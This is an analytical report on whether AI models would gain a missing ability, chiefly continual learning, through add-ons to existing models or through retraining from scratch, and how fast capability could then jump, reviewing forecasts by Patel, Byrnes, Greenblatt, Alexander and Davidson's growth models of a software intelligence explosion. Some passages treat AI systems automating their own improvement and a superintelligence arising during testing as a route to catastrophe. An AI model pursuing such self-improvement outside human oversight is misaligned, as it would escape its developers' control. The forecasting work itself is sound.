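# Adding a missing capability to existing AI models versus retraining from scratch

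## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

Developers could give AI systems an ability that present systems lack by two routes. They could attach something to existing models, such as a memory or a small trained part, or they could train a new model from scratch, perhaps with a different design. Many researchers think that current models lack some ingredient of general intelligence, and they disagree about which route could supply it. The answer affects how abruptly AI capability could rise, because an attachment might work on models already in service soon after its discovery, whereas a new model must first be trained for weeks or months. Several methods fall between the two routes, and much of the evidence comes from them.

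### How developers train a model and people use it

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to correct the model's mistakes. The trained weights store the model's knowledge and abilities. The arrangement of the units is called the architecture. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of an input that matter most for interpreting the rest.

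In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the network through methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage takes less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

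Inference is the use of a finished model to compute a reply to a request from its weights and the text it is given. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, according to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* A model can pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples in that window without any change to its weights, but it doesn't retain what it picked up after the conversation ends. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that manages its context, its tools and its repeated attempts at a task.

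### Why a released model is frozen

Developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged once it is in service, and such a model is called frozen. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that a chat assistant that seems to remember a user is drawing on notes that software has saved in a separate database.

The oldest reason for this practice is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new abruptly loses earlier abilities. Sources disagree about how badly this affects large models. Transformer describes the problem as no less inevitable in large language models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which forgetting during repeated fine-tuning grew worse as models increased in size from 1 to 7 billion weights. The essay *What are the real problems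 of continual learning?* counters that language models go through a series of training stages on very different data, and that the whole procedure would fail if each stage wiped out the one before. That seems a good argument against the word "catastrophic", but it is a weaker argument that updates from unplanned daily use would be harmless, since developers plan the training stages and test the result.

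Developers would have reasons to freeze weights even if forgetting were solved. Every update needs training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety tests, costs that Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, call prohibitive for many organisations. Malicious users could corrupt a model that changed with each piece of feedback. Providers also save money by processing many users' requests together through one set of weights, which they could not do if the weights differed from user to user.

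Developers update released models by fine-tuning them further, which keeps the models current without a second pretraining run. Transformer therefore exaggerates when it says that an update means retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material.

### Continual learning as the missing ingredient

In this report, a missing ingredient is an ability or mechanism that current models are said to lack and general AI is said to need. The usual candidate is continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills and knowledge from experience after release without losing old ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) popularized the claim when he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem".

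People who name this gap disagree about how deep it is. In an April interview, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning among the unsolved problems, along with memory and reasoning, but he still expects general AI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Others want larger changes. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a new framework in which a controller switches between learning by observation and learning by action, which The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* summarises. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, though he also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". DeepMind's Genewein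 (2026) lists "technological paradigm shifts" as one of four pathways beyond human-level AI in *What comes after AGI?*. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a Romanian report on that essay, includes continual learning among the things current models still do poorly.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disputes the claim. He expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special mechanism. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats the gap as important but grants that no particular goal obviously requires closing it. For example, a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still find something new there.

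This disagreement is partly about what "learning" means. If saved notes count, products already on sale have some continual learning. Hou and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that the harness does part of the job of continual learning but by a different mechanism, because people do most of the editing and what accumulates there is tied to one project or set of tools.

### Six steps from one route to the other

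It helps to order the methods by how much of the trained model they leave in place.

1. Software around a frozen model. The memory features of Claude and ChatGPT summarise earlier conversations into a user profile and insert it into the context window when a new conversation starts.
2. A small trained part beside frozen weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds thin layers of new weights and trains only those. Google lets customers of its Vertex AI platform adapt Gemini models in this way, and an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video.
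3. Weight updates during use. In TTRL, a kind of test-time training, a model produces several answers to a question that has no answer key, and a training step rewards the answers that match the majority.
4. Conversion, which means replacing part of a trained model's architecture and continuing its training. Google researchers took Meta's Llama 3, exchanged one type of layer for blocks that keep updating at different speeds, and trained the result on 15 billion more tokens.
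5. A new pretraining run with the old architecture. The standard case is a larger transformer trained on more data. Larger training runs account for most of the past decade's progress, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although more recent gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.
6. A new architecture trained from scratch. The Google researchers also built Hope, a model without attention in which almost all the weights can change during use, and trained it from random weights at a size of 1.3 billion.

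An add-on, or bolt-on module, is anything that gives a trained model a new ability without a new pretraining run. Steps 1 to 3 are add-ons, and steps 5 and 6 are full retraining. A further round of ordinary post-training is also an add-on, similar to step 3 except that the developer changes the weights before release and every user gets the same result.

Some systems are hard to place. Titans, an earlier Google design, runs a small memory module that changes its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the core of the model stays fixed. In operation this resembles step 3, but the researchers trained the module and the core together, so the system they tested came from a step 6 training run. The comparison between routes depends on how an ability gets into a model, and a part that looks detachable in a diagram may depend on the core it was trained with. An ability can also move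 along the range after it is discovered. SKILL0, a method described by Hou and colleagues, first collects reusable skills in an external library and later trains them into the weights.

Training compute also doesn't rise evenly from step to step. It is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The Llama conversion used 8 billion weights and 15 billion tokens, and the Hope run used 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, so by this estimate they used about the same amount of compute. However, the converted model already had the benefit of Meta's original pretraining.

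### Three quantities behind the word "sudden"

A forecast of a sudden jump can refer to the time from a discovery to the first working system, the time from that system to general use, or the size of the gain. A jump can be sudden in one of these senses but not in the others.

Turning a discovery into a working system often takes a long time, even when the idea looks simple. Patel gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step on problems with checkable answers. By his count it came two years after GPT-4, a delay he attributes to engineering, debugging and discarding alternatives. (GPT-4's launch is only a stand-in for the date of the idea, so the figure is rough.) Google's researchers described Titans at the end of 2024, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) reports finding no test of it on a model larger than 760 million weights. The delay also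 depends on the route. A developer can try new software on a finished model the same day, but on steps 5 and 6 an idea that already works at small scale still has to wait for a full pretraining run.

The second interval runs from the first working system to its adoption across the fleet, meaning all the copies of AI models running for users at a given time. A provider that serves millions of people from one set of weights can replace that set, whether the new weights come from an add-on or a wholly new model. So even if the first system takes a long time to arrive, everyone else may get it soon afterward. Some add-ons could spread slowly, however, because a file of instructions written for one company's project works less well at another company, and weights that change separately for each user are expensive to serve. For that reason, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that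 weight updates will first appear where a provider can compute them offline and share them among many users.

The size of a gain has to be judged against the existing trend, because AI models improve every few months without any special discovery. A fleet-wide jump means a gain well above that trend that reaches most of the fleet within days or weeks. The second interval must therefore be short, but the first can be any length. An idea could take ten years to become a working system and still cause a fleet-wide jump. A modest improvement would not qualify, even if it reached every user overnight.

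### A single jump or a continuing rise

The size of a gain is also complicated to measure, because the full gain may appear as soon as someone switches on a new part, or it may build up afterwards. Tablan and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. They gave two frozen models an external memory, a store outside the weights that a model can search and write to, and tested them on 97 customer-service tasks in banking. The models attempted each task four times. After every attempt, the model received feedback and wrote a short rule into the store, which started empty.

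On the first attempt, the models with memory did no better than the same models without it, but they kept improving as the store filled. Mistral Large, an open model, reached 1.6 times its baseline success rate when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after a failure. In a second experiment, the researchers froze the filled stores and let each model search the other's. This produced a one-off gain with no learning period, raising Mistral's success rate by 22 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by almost 7.

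The numbers warrant some caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The tasks were also repeated, so the results may reflect recall of solved cases more than growing skill. These concerns do not affect the two shapes.

Continual learning in the full sense would add a continuing rise on a much larger scale because, as Patel stresses, copies of a model could pool what they learn. The steepness of the rise would depend on how much the copies experience and how often a developer merges the results. Merging could also happen in stages. In a reply to Patel, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described developers adding a round of fine-tuning on fresh data every week and eventually every day. This would produce a series of small jumps that look like a smooth rise over a longer period.

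The distinction also matters when testing a model at release. Hou and colleagues note that a fixed benchmark measures the ability a model ships with. A model that had just gained the ability to learn might therefore score the same as its predecessor at first and pull ahead only after weeks of work.

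## Arguments about which route would bring a sudden jump

The most detailed argument for a sudden jump, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, assumes a new design trained from scratch, although an add-on seems faster because it needs no new pretraining run. Forecasters disagree more about whether the missing capability would work with existing models at all, and how well its first version would perform, than about how long it would take to add.

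### Copies that pool their experience

In June 2025 Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once developers solve continual learning. His argument has three premises:

- Models fail to replace employees mainly because they cannot learn on the job.
- Once they can, companies will put copies to work in many occupations, and every copy will gain experience.
- The copies, unlike human workers, can combine what they have learned.

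In effect, one AI would then be learning every job in the economy. Patel concludes that it might quite rapidly become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in nearly every field, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

The claim that learning is the main obstacle is open to dispute. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that something else usually holds models back. In software engineering, for example, they could not match a person who had three hours for a task, which he blamed on general confusion and poor skills as agents. Later progress in that field supports him, because developers achieved it while the models in service stayed frozen. In February 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira cited measurements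 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that models could handle tasks of several hours, perhaps as many as 14. The upper figure was uncertain because METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks.

Patel did not expect the "discontinuity" to happen overnight. He expected companies to release a broken early version of continual learning first, because they have an incentive to release any innovation quickly. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He also saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, so he was not predicting an easy add-on.

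In December 2025 he returned to the subject and compared continual learning with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the context window. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated that ability in 2020, and developers have been improving it ever since. He expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He did not expect the first company to gain a decisive lead, because rivals could study the feature, reproduce it and improve on it.

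Patel expected a crude first version on both occasions, and his expected date barely moved, but he changed his premise about pooling. In June he put no limit on the value of combined experience. By December he expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would seldom meet an important situation that all the others had missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies, so that each further improvement of the same proportion would take several times as many copies. That correction seems sensible for routine work but is less convincing for research, where rare problems matter more and a very large number of copies might still turn up something new. Both versions of the argument also assume that developers can merge the updates from many copies without spoiling them.

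The point about rivals is an argument against a runaway leader, but not against a general rise in capability. If anything, copying by rivals would help an improvement reach the whole fleet, though over months rather than days.

A crude first version could also mature quickly if research moves faster than its usual pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, the co-writer of *AI 2027* who described the weekly fine-tuning runs, gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research, so that innovations that seem several years away arrive within the same year. In his scenario, a makeshift form of continual learning appears in early 2027 and gives way to a more elegant one by the middle of that year.

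### A stock of knowledge without a path into it

An overhang is existing ability or computing power that one further discovery would release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* applies the idea to memory. A model's weights already hold more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates score around 70% and leading models score above 90%. The context window also gives a model an excellent working memory, in which it often learns about as efficiently as a person.

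The model lacks a path from the context window to the weights. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new lasting memories. According to the essay, if researchers built this path, models that were already strong would suddenly begin to accumulate skills, and general capability could jump.

However, a path between the two memories may not be enough, because one reader of the essay argued that the real bottleneck is training data. To teach models to handle long contexts, developers train them on books, PDF files and joined fragments of text, which rarely show anyone failing, receiving feedback and improving. A network with a suitable memory might therefore never have learned how to learn from experience. Large companies could pay to collect better data, but the ability would then grow with the data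 instead of appearing when someone connected the two memories. Developers also may not be able to attach the path to a finished model. The essay relies on Titans and Hope, whose memory parts were pretrained or converted together with the rest of the network.

The essay's comparison suggests faster progress more than a sudden jump. It likens continual learning to the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models in late 2024. METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. By the essay's figures, this length doubled about every 7 months over six years, and every 4 to 5 months from 2024. Over one year, the older rate multiplies the length by about 3.3, and the newer rate by between 5 and 8. An acceleration of that size would have large effects within a few years, but users would hardly notice it in the week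 the new method arrived.

Better software might also use up the overhang before anyone builds the path. The essay grants that external notes, longer context windows and better retrieval could be enough in practice, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that repeated summaries lose information and that learning inside the context window probably recombines concepts the model already has. But if the software is enough, the gain will come gradually as harnesses improve.

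Others find a sudden discovery more plausible. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that memory features, tools, LoRA adapters and periodic fine-tuning could already address many of Patel's complaints, and that a technique on the scale of reasoning training might address the rest. He also disputed Patel's two-year timeline for OpenAI's o1. He roughly estimated that companies spent most of that time finding the idea and committing to it, and needed about four months to implement it once they knew it worked. He quoted Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who similarly thought the limitation might hold until someone discovered "a magic trick" to remove it.

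Reasoning training is a fair precedent for the add-on route, since developers applied it to already pretrained models. But one success is weak evidence about how soon developers will find another such method, or whether it will work well from the start.

### Why a new design might be the faster route

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the Astera Institute, does not believe that adding one missing connection would let language models learn as humans do. He uses "continual learning" to mean the open-ended growth of new concepts that build on other new concepts, not just the ability to remember more facts. He illustrated the difference in an interview with Liron Shapira by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years without new training data. Humans invented language, science and technology in much the same position, but Byrnes does not think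 the models could do anything comparable.

Part of Byrnes's case is about the limits of imitation. He thinks that language models get most of their power from pretraining, which teaches them to reproduce human text. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict another program's moves at every stage as that program learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. If the developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on, Byrnes predicts that it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, though the original program might. The original program improves because a learning rule keeps changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes within its temporary calculations, which he considers impossible in practice. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it, because it could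 find the original learning rule and run it.

He applies similar reasoning to textbooks. Suppose a model's training data contain no linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices), and a user puts several textbooks on the subject into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard new problems or take the subject further. The model produces each token by passing the text through the same fixed stack of layers, and it cannot make sense of the later ideas without the earlier ones, which it has not absorbed. In his view, its own notes do not help, because it reads them with the same unchanged weights.

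Critics have a good answer to part of this argument. A model that reasons in writing can write down an intermediate conclusion, and its first layers can start from those words when they compute the next token. The number of layers therefore limits a single pass through the network but not a chain of many passes. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading. Byrnes replies that such notes are only a longer textbook. He also says that nobody has run the experiment with linear algebra removed, so neither side has a result to cite.

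Byrnes also doubts that post-training could supply the ability. He does not expect a closed group of language models to invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. In the interview he said that open-ended weight updates would take a different basic way of building AI. His case is weaker here, because the argument about imitation applies to frozen models and so cannot rule out a system that is repeatedly trained on its own best work. When his host proposed a harness that takes notes and starts a new training run every few days, Byrnes answered by describing how much companies spend on specialised data for coding. That may explain why models are better at some things than others, but not why the proposed loop would fail. He no longer says that language models will "plateau", and he conceded that their present abilities would probably have surprised him if he had ever made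 a firm guess.

None of this makes a new design arrive suddenly. For that, Byrnes adds three claims:

- A fairly simple learning procedure produces human intelligence. His evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which repeats roughly the same circuit throughout and whose plan must fit into a small genome.
- The procedure needs little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run a human-level system.
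- Once a system of this kind does anything impressive, little research remains. He guesses that superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work.

Byrnes infers from these claims that it would take zero to two years to get from a design that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence, with full training runs of perhaps a couple of weeks. If he is right about the compute, most of today's retraining delay disappears, and a developer who starts from random weights loses little time compared with one who adds the missing capability to an existing model. However, the graphics-card figure is a guess about how the brain works, and no existing system demonstrates it.

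Byrnes expects superintelligence to emerge during testing, possibly before the developer has put the system into regular use, in a world that otherwise looks much like the present one. Models already in service would not share in the jump, at least at first. Consistent with this, he told his interviewer that he expects either catastrophe or utopia to come before widespread job losses.

### Weak early versions and large amounts of compute

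Greenblatt replies to Byrnes that engineers usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. An early version of the new design would use compute inefficiently, so the first useful system would need a large cluster of chips. Greenblatt expects someone to automate much of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the early version with language models to get better results from both. The new design would then join the existing trend at some point, though it might make the trend steeper.

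The game of Go offers some evidence about how quickly a system that learns from scratch can pass through the range of human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best, while less than tripling the total compute used. Greenblatt thinks this single run exaggerates the speed, partly because the final version used a larger network and much longer training. He estimates that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Whether that is a lot depends on how much spare compute the developer has, and Greenblatt calls the range very small in some ways.

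Byrnes accepts that weak versions will come first but thinks they will be too weak to matter. Language models already do so much that a new design will attract little attention until it surpasses them at something, and he believes researchers will have nearly finished developing it by then. He also doubts that combining the new design with a language model would help. A language model learns to repeat what people write in a given context, whereas a person who hears something baffling asks what it means. Byrnes expects a built-in habit of imitation to interfere with that kind of understanding. Many developers would presumably try the combination anyway, because they already have language models and the experiment would be a small expense compared with the possible reward.

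Evolution provides another argument for a gradual transition. It proceeds by small changes, so each innovation in the human brain should have brought some advantage when it appeared. If intelligence consists of twenty such innovations, engineers who have found ten of them might already have a useful system. But engineers may discover the innovations in a different order, and a partial set may then not work, just as a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

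Greenblatt put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with a roughly 400-fold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. He gave about a 3% chance to a version closer to Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. These estimates are his own judgements, and he described the last as unstable. He thinks that people who work on AI safety tend to underrate the possibility of a large jump.

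Greenblatt's reply to Patel includes a calculation of how such a jump could happen. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If a new design could learn as well as a person from the same data and computation, one training run could contain thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt agrees that vastly superhuman systems would then follow almost immediately. He expects a slower transition because he thinks that AI will automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, and that early systems will need more data or computation than people do.

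Large data centres make the arrival of an inefficient design more gradual, because developers can use it early, but make the arrival of an efficient design more abrupt, because the compute to exploit it is already there.

### What would happen if language models stopped improving

The blogger Scott Alexander expects a new paradigm to cause neither a long delay nor a jump. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he addresses people who think that general AI must be far away because language models cannot become general AI. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. A common way to write the rule, for something that has lasted t years, is

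P(it lasts more than y further years) = t / (t + y).

The median wait is then t years, with a one-in-four chance of a wait shorter than t/3. The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 the median wait for an equally important advance was nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is about five. The formula does not use any information about AI research, and the result depends on which discoveries one chooses to count. It supports the modest conclusion that the need for a new paradigm would not by itself put general AI decades away.

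Alexander then argues that retraining would add little to the wait. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. He also thinks that laboratories do not pursue other designs because language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories tried proposals they already had, after which progress would resume where it had stalled, at the same rate.

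For that to happen in months, a suitable proposal must already exist. Alexander himself estimates only a one-in-four chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. The two forecasts are compatible only if laboratories already have ideas for alternatives and mainly lack a reason to invest in them. A few months also leaves little time for testing, because pretraining runs last weeks or months and a laboratory could complete perhaps one or two attempts at full scale. The researcher Tom Davidson's growth model is an attempt to quantify delays of this kind. Small experiments would help laboratories choose between proposals, but a design that works at small scale may work less well at a larger one.

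It is also unclear why progress should resume at the old rate. Alexander relies on computing power that companies have already built, but that same computing power would produce a jump if the new design learned as efficiently as a person. His forecast is reasonable if new paradigms mainly let developers keep improving results by adding scale, as he says earlier ones did. It would fail if the new paradigm needed far less compute for the same result, as Byrnes expects.

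### Four combinations and the pace each one implies

Most of the disagreement is about whether the missing capability can be added to existing models and whether it is crude or mature when it arrives. Its maturity has more influence on the size of the initial jump, while whether it can be added mostly determines if the jump occurs across existing models or in one new system.

Some forecasts fit more than one combination. In June 2025 Patel leaned towards a new kind of model, but in December he described a feature that rivals could copy and did not commit to a route. Greenblatt's argument about weak early versions applies to both routes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* belongs with the mature add-ons because it predicts a step change, although it also expects serving costs to limit the first applications. The argument for a fleet-wide jump is the least developed of the four because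 the essay does not explain why the first working version would be good.

| | Crude on arrival | Mature on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches to existing models | Repeated small gains as developers improve the method and rivals copy it. Patel's December 2025 forecast fits here and implies years. Kokotajlo expects months. Greenblatt expects something similar if developers can mix the new method with language models. | A fleet-wide jump within days or weeks, possibly followed by a steeper rise. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* comes closest to this forecast, and Buterin's remark allows for it. |
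| Needs a new model | A pause or slow start, then progress near the old trend over successive training runs. Alexander expects this after a few months of searching. Patel leaned this way in June 2025, and Greenblatt considers it likely if a new paradigm proves necessary. | An abrupt jump in one new system, zero to two years after the design first looks relevant, while existing models stay as they are. Byrnes expects this. |

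## Growth models of the delay that retraining causes

If every improvement in AI required a new model, developers would have to wait for each one to train. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, named this wait as one of two main obstacles to rapid self-improvement by AI. Tom Davidson estimated the delay in a research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. Using one method, he estimated a slowdown of about 20%. Using another, he estimated that the whole process would take about three times as long.

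In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while the hardware stays the same. Davidson's calculations begin when AI has taken over all of AI research. They track the best system inside a developer's data centre, so they leave out the time until users get it. They also treat progress as a stream of ordinary improvements, with no single missing ingredient. They are still useful for comparing the two routes because they isolate and quantify one disadvantage of full retraining, the delay it causes.

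### How quickly progress would speed up

Davidson measures acceleration by N, the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. A lower N means faster acceleration. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when a gain in quality or speed helps research as much as twice as many copies would. Davidson's central estimate of N is about 5, but he thinks N could be as low as 2 or above 10.

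If the first doubling takes a time D, each later one takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. With N = 5, every doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Because the times shrink by a constant proportion, infinitely many of them fit into a finite period:

total time = D / (1 − 2^(−1/N)).

For N = 5, the total is 7.7 times D, at which point software in the model "goes to infinity". Davidson uses this as a convenient endpoint and says that real systems would reach some other limit sooner.

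Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive N from two quantities. The first, r, is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The second, p, is how many times the pace doubles when twice as much research labour works in parallel. Then

1/N = p × (1 − 1/r),

so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. With r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, N comes to 5.6, which they round to 5.

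The value of r is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better training also yields more capable models and post-training adds further gains. They then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the hardware is fixed and improvements get harder to find. At 1.2, N would be 20. They describe 2.5 as close to the median of the cases in which progress accelerates, but their range for r puts that median nearer 1.9, which makes N about 7. Figures from Chan and colleagues, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use to illustrate their model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, imply a lower N of about 2.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises this line of work for its weak data and misspecified models. An N of five is therefore reasonable for a worked example but weakly supported as an estimate.

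### One extra doubling for faster training

Davidson's first method divides AI progress into two steps, improving the software and then retraining the AI. To double the overall pace, a developer has to double the speed of both steps.

With N = 5, five software doublings make AI systems good enough to double the speed of the research step, but training still takes as long as before. Normally, a twofold gain in training efficiency goes into a smarter model. The developer can instead use a sixth doubling to train an equally smart model with half the computation, and so in half the time. The overall pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

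By the same reasoning, retraining adds one doubling whatever N is. This multiplies the number of software doublings needed for the pace to double by (N + 1)/N, so retraining slows acceleration proportionally more when it would otherwise be faster. In Davidson's most aggressive case, the number rises from one to two. The formula for total time shows a similar pattern if the first doubling takes equally long with and without retraining. Moving from N = 5 to N = 6 lengthens the explosion by 19%, and moving from N = 1 to N = 2 lengthens it by 71%.

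Davidson assumes that the steps happen one after the other. This overstates the delay, because researchers can keep improving software while a model trains. He also assumes that halving the computation halves the training time, which holds only if a developer can still spread the smaller job across all its chips. If it can't, he says, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

### A simulation with and without retraining

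For the second method, Davidson built two spreadsheets. In both, he assumes that a developer has just finished training a general AI in 100 days, with 10²⁹ operations, and now uses the same chips for further progress. He also assumes that software improves about ten times as fast as it did when he wrote the note.

One spreadsheet has no retraining. All the computing power goes into finding better algorithms, and each discovery helps the AI systems immediately. The other spreadsheet has continuous retraining. Half of the computing power goes into algorithms and half into further training of the AI. A better algorithm now helps only as new training accumulates, and at first the new training is small beside the 100 days already invested. After 60 days, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, yet the total stock of effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. It reaches 2.5 times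 the original by day 100 and 13 times by day 200. (Davidson's text says "more than 3X" and "100X" for the last two dates, which doesn't match his own table.)

When N = 3, software would double in about 35 days if AI labour stayed at its initial level. Software goes to infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. When Davidson repeated the calculation with an initial training run of 30 days, the 16 months fell to 10.

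| N | First software doubling, with AI labour held fixed (months) | No retraining (months to the model's limit) | Retraining, first run of 100 days (months) | Retraining, first run of 30 days (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | no figure |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The last row is fast partly because Davidson also more than halved the first doubling time there. He regards such values as very extreme. Excluding them, he concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months if the first run takes 100 days, or within 7 months if it takes 30 days.

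### Why the two methods disagree

For N = 3, the first method predicts that retraining lengthens the explosion by about 30%, while the simulation predicts that it more than triples the length. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of training runs at the start. In the first method, developers shorten their runs as research speeds up, so a 100-day run has shrunk to about 10 days by the time software is improving ten times faster. The simulation starts with research already ten times faster, but with runs that still take 100 days. Starting with 30-day runs instead reduces the slowdown from roughly threefold to roughly twofold, which supports this explanation.

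*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. For small departures from the existing trend, the rate at which they grow is approximately

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ),

where v is the speed of research, σ is how quickly improvements get harder to find, R is the strength of the feedback from better AI to further progress, and τ is the delay before an improvement feeds back. The delay does not affect whether the departures grow, which requires only that R be above 1. But if research becomes very fast while the delay stays the same, the expression approaches (R − 1)/(Rτ). At that stage, a further doubling of research speed achieves almost nothing, while halving the delay doubles the rate of growth. Davidson's simulation starts close to that situation.

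Retraining therefore matters most when automation of research arrives abruptly, before anyone has had a reason to shorten training. One example would be an unexpected discovery that turned ordinary models into capable researchers. The long training runs already in use would delay the next few generations if the discovery required a new model, but not if it could be added to existing ones.

Davidson claims that retraining affects the most explosive scenarios most. This is a claim about proportional slowdown, and only the first method clearly supports it. In the simulation with a 100-day run, retraining slows progress by a factor of 3 to 3.5 for every value of N. The slower scenarios lose far more months, with 19 lost at N = 4.3 and about 3 at N = 1.5.

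### How far the simulation resembles full retraining

Despite the note's title, the simulated developer never starts again from random weights. New training adds to the original 100 days of training, which keep their value throughout. If the developer did start again on day 60, with half the computing power and algorithms four times as efficient, the new run would need 50 days, until day 110, just to equal the first model. Under continuous retraining, effective training has more than doubled by day 100. A model retrained from scratch would also improve in steps, because an unfinished model does no research.

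Continuous retraining is closer to converting an existing model than to training from scratch, and it suits improvements that leave the old weights usable. If the architecture is completely new, the developer might lose the earlier investment, and the simulation would then understate the delay. Ege Erdil, who has argued that a software intelligence explosion would not go far, made a version of the simulation in which every model must start from scratch. Davidson links to it but reports no results from it.

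A second problem is that the retraining spreadsheet has only half as much computing power for research, which overstates the delay caused by waiting for training to finish. In Davidson's set-up, this doubles the time for the first round of research from 30 days to 60. Halving the speed of research throughout would turn the 5 months of the N = 3 case into 10, even if every discovery still took effect immediately. Those 5 extra months equal the entire slowdown in the 30-day version and nearly half of it in the 100-day version. The two effects are hard to separate exactly, because the other half of the computing power also makes the AI better. Still, much of the tripling comes from the chips that training uses rather than the wait for it to finish.

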